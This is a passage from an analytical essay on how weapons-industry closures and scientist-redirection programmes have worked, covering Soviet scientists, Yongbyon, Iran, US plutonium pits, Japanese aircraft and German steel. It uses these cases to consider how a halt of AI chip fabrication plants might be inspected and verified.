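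The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a talk by Ball, describes a survey of more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. About a fifth said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, including 12 percent of those with Western grants and 25 percent of the rest. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

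With around 300 scientists in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points is probably too large to be chance, but that doesn't show that the grants caused it. Scientists who win Western grants may already have Western colleagues and hopes of a career there, which would make them less interested in North Korea anyway. A better comparison would be with scientists who had applied and been turned down, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied. Respondents may also have given the answer they thought was respectable, particularly if they hoped for another grant. The ISTC programme itself paid for the survey.

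The survey also left out the scientists who worried governments most, those at the main nuclear weapons laboratories, because Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its institutes. Ball and Gerber surveyed scientists in other fields that could be relevant to weapons. Those who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to move than the others, which gives some reason to think the results might also hold for scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

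### Who was paid, and for what jobs?

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined who had received money from the Energy Department's surviving programme. The department reported that it had supported more than 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects, covering 6,453 people, and found that 54 percent of these people had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen percent were born in 1970 or later and were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

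The people who claimed no weapons experience received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 for each of the others. The programme therefore directed more money to experienced people, but much less selectively than its own rules required. At least 60 percent of the people on each project were supposed to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects did not meet that requirement.

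These figures depend on scientists' own accounts, and a scientist might hide secret work or invent some to qualify for the money. In one dispute, auditors found that 90 percent of a project's participants had no weapons experience, while officials at the American laboratory in charge insisted that the Russians were under orders not to discuss any such experience. GAO noted that the project's leader and other scientists had been free to declare their backgrounds when they were paid. In another case, an American official was confident that a project was supporting former biological weapons scientists, but its Russian leader told GAO that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work. The Energy Department cancelled the project.

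The job figures were weaker still. They came from companies and institutes, and nobody checked them. One company had divided its spending in Russia and Ukraine by an average engineer's salary and reported the result as jobs. An institute that had reported 350 jobs could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. The department credited a nuclear fuel project with 510 jobs, but most depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and when that money ran out, no more than 12 people remained. Across the programme, 898 of the 2,790 jobs were part-time, and the people in them could keep working at a weapons institute.

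GAO recommended that the department reassess whether it still needed the programme, but the department disagreed. Officials at Livermore argued that even young scientists with no weapons experience belonged in the programme, because older colleagues could pass their expertise on to them. Tacit knowledge does spread that way, but this argument would justify paying almost anybody at a weapons institute for as long as the institute existed.

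### How many transfers did the programmes prevent?

Nobody knows whether new jobs kept weapons scientists from selling their skills, and neither the survey nor the audit could have answered this. GAO showed that much of the money went to people who probably had no weapons secrets to sell. That is evidence of waste, but the other 46 percent of recipients could have included somebody who would otherwise have gone to Iran. Ball and Gerber measured willingness, but a willing scientist also needs an offer, a way out of the country and skills the buyer can use.

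Suppose the grants caused the whole 13-point gap. Then 1,000 grants would leave 130 fewer scientists willing to consider a move. If one in a hundred willing scientists would eventually have gone, those grants prevented about one transfer. If only one in ten thousand would have gone, it would take nearly 80,000 grants to prevent one. The survey is consistent with either rate. In its testimony to Congress, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO acknowledged "inherent difficulties" in assessing how aid affects scientists' motives.

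The feared exodus of weapons scientists didn't happen, but the grants alone don't explain this, because many people who received no help didn't sell their knowledge either. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that tens of thousands of Russian weapons specialists had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities, and that few had sold secrets. Most of Ball and Gerber's respondents felt responsible for how others used their research and put Russia's interests ahead of their own.

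Demand for foreign weapons scientists may also have been lower than Western governments assumed. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. States sent their own scientists abroad to train, often under civilian nuclear programmes, and then brought them home. South Africa, for example, sent people to laboratories in Europe and the United States from the 1960s. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while the West was paying Russian scientists not to go to Iran. Such training mostly concerned civilian technology, but Carrigan thinks governments watched the people leaving Russia so closely that they neglected those coming in.

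### The donors and Russia walk away

By 2007 Russian officials said that their economy was strong and their scientists no longer posed a risk. Staff at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said that salaries were paid regularly and that there was little danger of anyone moving to a country of concern. They worried more about losing people to the United States and Western Europe.

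In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC, and Moscow later said it would leave by 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* explains that Russian officials considered the work finished, because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died. They also disliked the centre's tax exemption and suspected foreigners of using it to spy. Russian scientists had strongly supported the ISTC but no longer had enough political influence to save it.

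Russia did leave the ISTC, which now has its headquarters in Astana, Kazakhstan. In *Kazakhstan*, its director, Angelieva (2025), reports more than 4,700 projects, about $1.5 billion in funding and 85,000 scientists supported since 1992. The ISTC was created in response to an emergency, but it now works in about 100 countries and describes its purpose partly as helping Kazakhstan develop its research.

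The United States, the most important founder of the Kyiv centre (STCU), is leaving it under a presidential memorandum of January 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026) reports that the centre had put more than $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, and that its board had approved $16.2 million for 2025. The European Union remains a donor. The withdrawal comes at a bad time, because Russia's invasion has displaced Ukrainian scientists and made their livelihoods insecure again, though most of those who worked on Soviet weapons must now be past retirement age.

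### The South African suppliers

Some skills did reach foreign weapons programmes. The clearest case involved engineers in South Africa, where inspectors had confirmed in the 1990s that the government had given up its bombs.

Libya was secretly buying a uranium enrichment plant from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who also supplied Iran and North Korea. The network needed a complicated system of pipes to carry gas through the plant. It approached Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer who ran a consulting firm near Johannesburg and had worked on South African government contracts. According to DW, the client paid him one million euros to find a South African company for the job. Wisser gave the job to an old friend, Johan Meyer, who co-owned Tradefin Engineering.

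Meyer had worked in South Africa's uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. He later admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he didn't know it was going to Libya. The South African programme had mainly used a different enrichment method, so Meyer wasn't simply selling a state secret. The network supplied the drawings, and Meyer could offer a workshop and experience of the industry, which may have been more useful.

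Wisser's conviction covered manufacturing for the Libyan plant between 1999 and 2003, according to the South African Government. Libya abandoned its weapons programmes in December 2003, and South African police arrested Meyer in September 2004. Meyer testified for the prosecution in exchange for the dismissal of his charges. Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007 and received a suspended 18-year sentence, Mail & Guardian's *German man pleads guilty in SA nuclear case* (2007) reported. His employee Daniel Geiges, a seriously ill Swiss engineer, received a suspended 13-year sentence, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*.

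This case fits poorly with the theory behind redirection, because all three men had civilian work. Meyer had left a weapons-related programme for private business, as the American programmes were meant to get Russian scientists to do, and his business made him useful to the network. A travel ban wouldn't have helped either, because the work came to South Africa, but better checks on orders and exports might have. A German court also convicted an engineer, Gotthard Lerch, who had supplied piping technology for the plant, though the Arms Control Association notes that the German authorities couldn't show he had knowingly helped a Libyan weapons programme. The redirection programmes never targeted Western engineers like him.

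### A Soviet specialist in Iran

The case closest to what governments had feared in 1992 became public in November 2011. The IAEA reported that a foreign expert, who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The agency didn't name him, but Dennis and others identify him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist. Dennis writes that Iran appears to have brought him in to teach its staff about specialised detonators.

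Danilenko denied working on nuclear weapons in Iran. He said he had gone to help make tiny industrial diamonds, a real product of explosives research, which was his field. The IAEA thought the same expertise had helped Iran with experiments relevant to a weapon. Both could be true if he taught a civilian technique to people who wanted it for those experiments.

Dennis, citing the political scientist Sharon Weiner, says the American programmes seem to have missed Danilenko. He had left weapons work around the time the Soviet Union collapsed and tried to make a living from diamonds, so he was no longer an obvious candidate for a grant through a weapons institute. The programmes were better at finding people who had stayed at the institutes than people who had left and might need money more.

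One specialist can't recreate a whole weapons industry, but a country that already has a programme may need much less than that. Carrigan describes how Iran lost a significant number of centrifuges before its engineers discovered that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced the machines. An experienced specialist could have quickly told them the cause.

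### Iraq and Libya after 2003

The United States extended redirection to Iraq and Libya in 2004. In Iraq it paid stipends to some former weapons scientists through a centre in Baghdad. But the occupation authorities had also dismissed senior members of the formerly ruling Baath Party from government jobs, and American forces detained several leading weapons scientists. Others fled the violence, and in these conditions it was easy to lose track of people.

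At least one Iraqi specialist went on to make weapons for a terrorist group. In 2015 the American military announced that an air strike had killed a man it called Abu Malik, who had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant, joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005 and later helped Islamic State with chemical weapons. A stipend might not have stopped him, since he seems to have joined partly to take a side in the war.

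Libya was an easier case because it had much less expertise to lose. Khan's network had offered it a nearly complete weapons complex, but Dennis thinks it is unclear who in Libya could have used it. The American programme there achieved little that GAO could measure. By May 2007, 97 percent of the money spent on Libyan projects had gone to managing and overseeing them from American laboratories.

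### German specialists after 1945

The victors of the Second World War treated Germany's scientists more roughly. Before dawn on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops began waking more than 2,000 German specialists and putting them on trains to the Soviet Union with their families and furniture. The United States moved about 1,600 to America, most of them on contracts, though many had few attractive alternatives in occupied Germany.

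These schemes stripped Germany of skilled people in order to use their skills, not to retire them. The Americans kept Wernher von Braun's rocket team largely together, and it went on to build the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet Union put many of its German rocket engineers on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. The Germans answered Soviet engineers' questions but learned little about Soviet rockets. By the time most of them went home in the 1950s, their knowledge was out of date.

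Isolation worked less well with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner who helped develop Soviet uranium centrifuges. The Soviet authorities kept him away from sensitive work for a couple of years before releasing him in 1956. He then rebuilt the centrifuge from memory in the United States and described it in a 1960 report. According to Carrigan, that report later helped Iraq's centrifuge scientists. Khan took designs for European machines of the same type to Pakistan, so the plant that Libya ordered in the 1990s also drew partly on Zippe's work.

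Job offers worked better with another group of Germans. In the early 1960s, German rocket engineers, some of them wartime veterans, were working for Egypt. Israel threatened them and sent letter bombs, and West Germany offered them work at home. Most had left Egypt within a few years. The threats and the job offers came at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

### Grants, jobs, travel limits or separation?

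Grants have the best evidence behind them, though it is weak. The science centres started paying within about two years of their founding agreements and reached tens of thousands of scientists whose own governments couldn't pay them. If the gap Ball and Gerber found is even partly due to the money, the grants also made scientists less willing to go abroad. By Angelieva's figures, the ISTC's total funding works out at about $18,000 for each scientist it has supported, which still seems a small price for reducing the risk that they would sell their skills.

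But grants kept weapons teams together at their old institutes. American officials knew that a project might sustain an institute that would otherwise have cut back, and staff at 10 of the 22 institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and retain younger scientists. This was tolerable in Russia because the country was keeping its nuclear weapons anyway and the aim was to stop exports of knowledge. It would be a serious flaw in a scheme meant to keep an industry closed, including one for chip engineers, because the donors would be paying to preserve know-how they wanted to fade.

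Permanent jobs elsewhere avoid this, but governments have been bad at creating them. The Nuclear Cities Initiative employed only 370 people when Russia wanted at least 30,000 jobs. Russia's economy grew about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006, and that recovery probably did far more for its scientists than any foreign programme. As the South African case shows, a former specialist with a good civilian business can still accept an order that helps a weapons programme.

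Travel limits can delay the transfer of knowledge while it goes out of date. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. But travel limits don't stop foreign students from coming to learn or customers from sending drawings. They also become harder to justify the longer they last, especially for people who have committed no crime.

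No government seems to have tried keeping teams apart on a large scale to stop proliferation. Something close to this happened by accident in Russia, where some institute directors told GAO that about half of their staff left within two years of the Soviet collapse, though most of these were junior scientists, technicians and support staff. If weapons production depends on teams, as the Soviet biological programme suggests, these departures may have reduced what a buyer could get more than the grants did. But they also made people harder to find, and Danilenko's case shows that a former specialist on his own can still be worth hiring.

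The most defensible approach is probably to pay everyone soon after a closure, before anyone knows who is dangerous, and then move people into unrelated work in different places while reducing their grants. The programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists managed the first step but mostly failed at the second. Even a programme that did both would need export controls on the firms that former specialists join or start, because the Khan network's South African engineers were able to work for it without leaving South Africa.

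## How long did closures last, and how fast were they reversed?

Paying weapons scientists to do other work may keep them from working for foreign buyers, but it doesn't stop their own government from calling them back. So how long a closure lasts depends on how much of the industry is left and how badly someone wants to restart it.

Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system with four kinds of parts: materials, such as buildings and equipment; competencies, or what people know how to do; meanings, or what a country thinks the weapons are for; and institutions, such as the offices and career paths that keep the work going. Governments have to keep renewing all four. If they stop, the system breaks down, and rebuilding it becomes much harder once the parts themselves start to disappear.

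Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from Koretsky, who studies how technologies end. In weak decline, a country stops making something but keeps nearly everything it would need to start again. In strong decline, so many of the machines, people and records are gone that restarting is more like starting from scratch.

Ritchie doesn't think any closure can be guaranteed to last, because a determined government could probably rebuild its weapons eventually. He calls his analysis speculative, since no established nuclear power has disarmed. But it implies that a government should be able to reverse a closure quickly if it gives up equipment but keeps its people, institutions and reasons for wanting the product, a prediction that can be tested against other closures.

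### Yongbyon

North Korea has closed its plutonium complex at Yongbyon twice. The first time, under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it idled a small reactor there and stopped building two larger ones. Inspectors monitored the idle reactor for eight years. When the agreement collapsed in December 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor within about three months.

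The second time, negotiators wanted something slower to reverse. Hecker (2008), a former director of Los Alamos who visited the site, recounts that North Korea shut and sealed the main plants on 15 July 2007 and let the IAEA back in. His slides from that year, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, called the plants "readily reversible" at that stage. North Korean workers then began disabling them under American supervision. The work covered a fuel factory, the small reactor and a reprocessing plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disablement Begins But Process Unclear*.

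The American negotiator spoke of at least ten disablement steps, the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* gives eleven, and a list from Yongbyon officials in Arms Control Wonk's *Hecker on Disablement* (2008) has twelve. Workers at the fuel factory removed tanks, furnaces and lathes but stored them instead of destroying them. Workers also began unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television cameras.

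Kim (2008), in *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation*, reported Hecker's estimate that North Korea would need 6 to 18 months, depending on how far the disablement went, to return to its old rate of about six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly one bomb's worth. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2008*, Hecker believed the leadership had decided to stop for good if the other governments kept their promises, but had "retained a hedge" in case they didn't.

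The deal held for 21 months. In September 2008 North Korea, angry that the United States still listed it as a sponsor of terrorism, told the IAEA that it would put nuclear material back into the reprocessing plant within a week, and barred inspectors from the building. The United States took North Korea off the list and the disablement resumed, but in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again. By November it had announced that it had reprocessed all the fuel rods.

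The reactor stayed shut for another four years, apparently because North Korea didn't try to restart it. In April 2013 the government announced that it would restart the reactor. Experts expected this to take about six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, and satellite images showed steam near the reactor after about five months. The reactor ran with interruptions at first, so returning to the old production rate probably took longer. Hecker's range therefore looks about right.

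Destroying the cooling tower made little difference. Heinonen, the former IAEA official who described the South African inspections, told VOA that North Korea could do without a tower by using river water, as a Syrian reactor had. CISAC, a Stanford research centre, found that North Korea did cool the reactor from the nearby river. In November 2010 North Korean officials also showed Hecker a new uranium enrichment plant they had built inside a hall of the disabled fuel factory.

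North Korea never revived the larger reactors, although nobody had disabled them. After 13 years in which the country did little or no work on them, Hecker judged that they "appear not salvageable". Their loss through neglect was probably the most valuable result of either agreement, because they could have produced dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium a year.

### Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to break the agreement. American officials expected breakout time to rise from two or three months to about a year.

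Iran removed about 13,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It stopped enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled the core with concrete. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016, six months after the deal, that Iran had done all of this.

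The concrete was hard to undo, but most of the other measures were not. Iran stored the centrifuges under IAEA seal at Natanz, its main enrichment site, where the underground halls remained. Its engineers could continue limited research on better centrifuges. Iran therefore gave up materials for a while but kept its competencies and institutions.

To make up for this, the deal put the workshops that made centrifuges under IAEA monitoring for 20 years. Inspectors tracked the rotors, which are the tubes that spin, and the bellows, which are flexible joints in some rotors. A secret enrichment plant would need hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, so if inspectors could account for every rotor, Iran couldn't equip such a plant without leaving a gap in the count. This avoided much of the completeness problem, because inspectors could count the parts a hidden plant would need instead of searching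 the whole country for it.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran kept to its main limits until July 2019, about three and a half years after the restrictions began, and then broke them one at a time. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and reached 60 percent purity in April 2021, higher than it had ever gone before the deal. Getting from the first breach to 60 percent took 21 months, but Iran was using each step to put pressure on other governments, so it could probably have moved faster.

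The monitoring broke down in stages as well. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra access that the deal gave inspectors. Cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to provide them later, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). In June 2022 Iran had all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal removed. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, rotors and bellows and could not restore it.

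A monitoring gap like this gets worse the longer it lasts. Suppose the workshops could make 300 centrifuges a month. After one unmonitored month, inspectors would be unsure about 300 machines, which might be too few to matter. After three years, they would be unsure about 10,800. They could count any that Iran installed at declared plants, but they couldn't rule out others.

By May 2024 Iran had nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). The institute later estimated that Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges, including some 14,700 advanced ones, Iran International reported. Iran therefore had more centrifuges than before the deal, and most of them were better, so the 13,000 it had put into storage no longer mattered much.

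Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed one of the three enrichment plants known to be operating and badly damaged or destroyed the other two. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began. That contains about 260 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, but the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

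By November 2025, IAEA inspectors had visited some of the 13 Iranian nuclear facilities that were not attacked but none of the seven that were (Al-Monitor, *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says*, 2025). The agency aims to detect a diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so by that standard a check had been overdue since July (IAEA, 2026). A new war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its verification work in Iran after that date (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026).

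Inspectors have since returned only to the undamaged power station at Bushehr, judging by The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, which covers the three months to November 2026. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

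Satellite images from around July 2026 showed repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* mentions further hits on nuclear facilities in the 2026 war, but Reuters reports no major strikes on them since June 2025.

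The bombing did much more physical damage than the deal. Iran may well have enriched little or no uranium since, but nobody outside Iran can confirm that. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran replied that the attacks had caused the standoff and that it had no guarantee that the United States wouldn't use inspectors' findings to choose targets. That may be partly an excuse, but any government whose factories had been bombed would share that worry. An attack on a chip plant could also end inspections there.

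### American plutonium pits

The United States closed its only large factory for plutonium pits almost by accident. Rocky Flats, near Denver, had made more than a thousand pits a year. In June 1989 federal agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year over safety problems. The government at first planned to reopen it, but the Cold War ended, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush cancelled the warhead that needed the pits. Contractors demolished the plant and finished the clean-up in 2005, at a cost of about $7 billion. Most of the site is now a wildlife refuge.

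Ritchie uses this period to show how a weapons complex can decline without anyone deciding to abolish it. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, officers saw less of a future in nuclear careers, and the laboratories struggled to recruit. Another site, Y-12 in Tennessee, stopped producing uranium parts in 1994 because of safety violations and restarted in the late 1990s. It still had its buildings and an active role. In 1998, an official estimated that moving Rocky Flats' capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

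Los Alamos took over pit production in 1996. It produced its first pit certified for use in the stockpile in 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped, and made about 30 over the next few years. Production then stopped again, and safety problems kept much of the lab's plutonium building out of operation between 2013 and 2016.

In 2018 NNSA decided to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River in South Carolina, where it would convert a half-built plant intended for reactor fuel. The law required it to reach 80 a year by 2030. Los Alamos finished the first pit for a new warhead in October 2024. At that point NNSA expected Los Alamos to reach 30 a year in about 2028 and Savannah River to start production no earlier than the 2030s.

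In 2023 GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in likely costs for reaching 80 pits a year, and found that NNSA had no complete cost estimate or full schedule. NNSA's own estimate for Savannah River alone later rose to between $18 billion and $25 billion. Even if everything goes to plan, the country will make less than a tenth as many pits a year as Rocky Flats once did.

Only part of the delay was time needed to restart. For most of it, the United States didn't badly need new pits. It had thousands left over from dismantled warheads, and in 2006 a panel of scientific advisers found that most types should last at least a century. Congress refused to fund a large new pit factory in the mid-2000s. The period since 2015, when Congress wrote production targets into law, is a better guide to how long a restart takes. Making one new pit for the stockpile took nine years, even at a laboratory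 that had made pits before and still had people working on plutonium.

The American experience with nuclear testing suggests that a government can't easily avoid such delays by planning to stay ready. After the United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, President Clinton ordered officials to stay able to carry one out within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call. But a 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University, which Ritchie cites, concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired Los Alamos official quoted in the study thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

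### Japan's aircraft makers

Japan built about 28,000 military aircraft in 1944, when roughly a million people worked in the industry. American bombing wrecked many of the factories. In November 1945 the occupation authorities banned everything to do with aviation, including research and university teaching, and the ban lasted until the spring of 1952.

Many of the engineers found other work quickly. Tadanao Miki, who had designed a navy bomber, went to the national railways and helped design the first bullet train. Tadashi Matsudaira, who had studied the vibrations that could shake a fighter apart, used that knowledge to keep trains stable at high speed. Tatsuo Hasegawa moved from aircraft to Toyota, where he led the development of the Corolla. A former employee of Nakajima, one of the largest aircraft makers, designed the first popular Subaru. After a few years, most of the engineers had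 little reason to return to aircraft work.

By one measure, Japan's aircraft industry recovered fast. By 1956, four years after the ban ended, Mitsubishi was assembling American F-86 jet fighters under licence. American firms supplied the design and much of the know-how. Japanese companies had also repaired American aircraft during the Korean War, when the United States needed somewhere nearby to do the work.

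Japan had much more trouble designing and selling its own airliners. Several famous wartime designers helped with the YS-11, a propeller airliner that first flew in 1962. It was a sound aircraft, but the makers sold only 182 and lost about 36 billion yen. Mitsubishi tried again in 2008 with a regional jet, later named the SpaceJet. It planned to deliver the first in 2013, postponed delivery six times, and gave up in February 2023 after spending about one trillion yen. The project struggled in large part because its engineers had little experience getting a new airliner certified as safe, and they had to redesign much of the aircraft when they learned what regulators expected.

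The ban only partly explains why Japan ended up as a dependent supplier. It came at a bad time, as other countries were moving to jet engines and pressurised cabins, often with military money. But West Germany was also banned from building aircraft, until 1955, and it later became a leading partner in Airbus, a European project with shared costs and a large market. Japanese companies had a small home market, could buy good American aircraft, and found steady work making parts for Boeing, eventually including about 35 percent of the 787's structure. Japan also had no large pre-war airliner business to regain. It might have become a supplier even without the ban, though probably a less dependent one.

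### German factories after 1945

The Allies took a much broader approach to German industry. Their plan of March 1946 would have cut it to about half its 1938 level, largely by removing or destroying some 1,500 plants. German steelworks could make no more than 5.8 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of their prewar output.

American and British officials soon regretted this. Their taxpayers were feeding the people in their zones, and the rest of western Europe needed German coal and steel. The officials also increasingly wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. In 1947 they raised the limits and shortened the list of plants to be dismantled, and in November 1949 they agreed to spare many of the plants still on it. Dismantling in the west ended in 1951. By then crews had taken equipment from about 700 plants and removed 6.7 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity.

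The effect on steel was short-lived. West Germany made about 12 million tonnes in 1950 and more than 20 million in 1955, over three times the original limit for all of Germany. It still had its steelworkers, engineers and managers, and customers were waiting. Many plants had also survived the war in better condition than they looked. Like Krupp after 1919, the factories could make other products in the meantime.

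The Soviet Union dismantled perhaps 30 percent of industrial capacity in its zone of Germany, compared with around 5 percent in the west. Much of the equipment rusted beside railway lines before anyone could use it. East Germany recovered more slowly than the west, which suggests that removing equipment can delay recovery if an occupier removes enough of it. The dismantling explains only part of the difference, because East Germany also paid heavy reparations from what it still produced, received no American aid and lost many skilled people to the west.

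### What made closures last?

In the table, restart time runs from the decision to resume work, as far as anyone can date it.

| Case | Form of closure | How long it lasted | What ended it | Restart time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor, 2007 | Disablement | 21 months under the deal; reactor off for 6 years | Collapse of talks | About 5 months to first operation | Unknown |
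| Iran, 2016 | Machines stored, one reactor core filled | About 3.5 years | US withdrawal, then Iranian breaches | 21 months to 60 percent enrichment | Unknown |
| Iran, 2025 | Bombing | 17 months so far, unverified | – | Unknown | Unknown |
| US pits, 1989 | Shutdown, then demolition | 18 years to the first certified pit | New demand for warheads | 11 years to the first; full rate not before the 2030s | At least $18–24 billion |
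| Japanese aircraft, 1945 | Bombing and a legal ban | Just over 6 years | Peace treaty and the Korean War | 4 years for licensed fighters; no lasting airliner business | About 1 trillion yen on the SpaceJet |
| West German steel, 1946 | Partial dismantling and output limits | Under 5 years | Cold War and European recovery | No full stop; above the 1946 limit by 1949 | No separate figure |

Physical destruction alone explains little about how long closures lasted. North Korea managed without the cooling tower it destroyed, West Germany made up for its lost steelworks within a few years, and Iran replaced its stored centrifuges with better ones. Destruction mattered more at Rocky Flats, where the government demolished the entire plant and had nowhere else to make plutonium pits in quantity.

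The loss of experienced staff fits the pattern better. The closures of Rocky Flats and the Japanese aircraft industry had the longest-lasting effects, and both lost most of their experienced teams to retirement or other work, while North Korea, Iran and West Germany kept theirs. This pattern also agrees with the economists' estimates of forgetting.

Motive explains these differences as well as the loss of people does. The United States had plenty of old pits and Japan could buy American aircraft, so both had less reason to restart production. The governments of North Korea, Iran and West Germany still wanted what they had given up. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether the long closures lasted because the people had left or because nobody was trying very hard to reverse them.

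South Africa offers a little evidence that a loss of motive can keep an industry closed even when skilled people are available. Many of the people who built its bombs were still in the country when it gave up the weapons, yet the government has not tried to rebuild them in 35 years, because it no longer wants them. The pits and the SpaceJet show that if the motive returns after the skilled people have gone, the government or company starts again anyway, but takes much longer and spends much more than planned.

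So motive probably determines most of whether a closure ends, while lost skill and equipment probably determine how long the restart takes. Ritchie's framework allows for both, since he separates a state's capacity to rebuild from its intent. The same distinction suggests a problem for a chip halt. Demand for pits nearly vanished after the Cold War, but customers would want AI chips from the first day of a halt. In that respect, the fabs look more like German steelworks than like Rocky Flats.

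These findings rest on only five industries. Three of them are nuclear, governments ran them for different reasons, and historians know them well partly because something dramatic happened to them. The result also depends on which products one counts. Japan's closure counts as lasting if the test is airliners, but Japan was producing fighters again within four years.

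## How could inspectors confirm that a chip plant had stopped?

Like the German steelmakers, the owner of a halted fab would have good reason to restart. The difficulty of inspection would depend on what the owner had promised. Inspectors could see from outside that a fab was gone, but a fab that had stopped making AI chips and still made other chips would look the same from outside as one that hadn't stopped.

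### What a fab shows to the outside

Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, covers about 230,000 square metres, including 42,000 for manufacturing, according to a newspaper description on a UC Davis web page. It runs day and night, and about 700 vehicles carry wafers along 21 kilometres of rail under the ceiling.

Much of the space outside a chip plant's clean room holds equipment that keeps the clean room running. A leading fab can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and each EUV machine uses roughly one megawatt. The plant purifies tens of thousands of tonnes of water a day and often gets its nitrogen from a gas plant next door. Tankers bring chemicals, lorries bring blank wafers, and thousands of people arrive for their shifts. Satellites can detect the traffic and the heat from the cooling equipment, and utility companies meter the plant's electricity and water use.

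These signs wouldn't help much in finding a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw a steady load around the clock. At a known fab, though, inspectors only need to notice when these signs change.

Even a large drop in electricity use can be ambiguous, because an idle fab still uses a lot of power. The owner has to keep filtering, cooling and drying the air to protect the machines, and these support systems often take around half of a fab's electricity. If consumption fell by half, the plant might be idle or might be running more slowly. A fall to almost nothing would be much better evidence that production had stopped, but it would also mean the owner had given up the clean room, so reopening would take longer.

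### What only an inspector inside can see

Nobody can tell from outside a plant which chips it is making. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors start with the plant's floor area and number of lithography machines, which limit how many chips it can produce. A plant with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can make the most advanced kinds. Inspectors could also sample chips partway through production.

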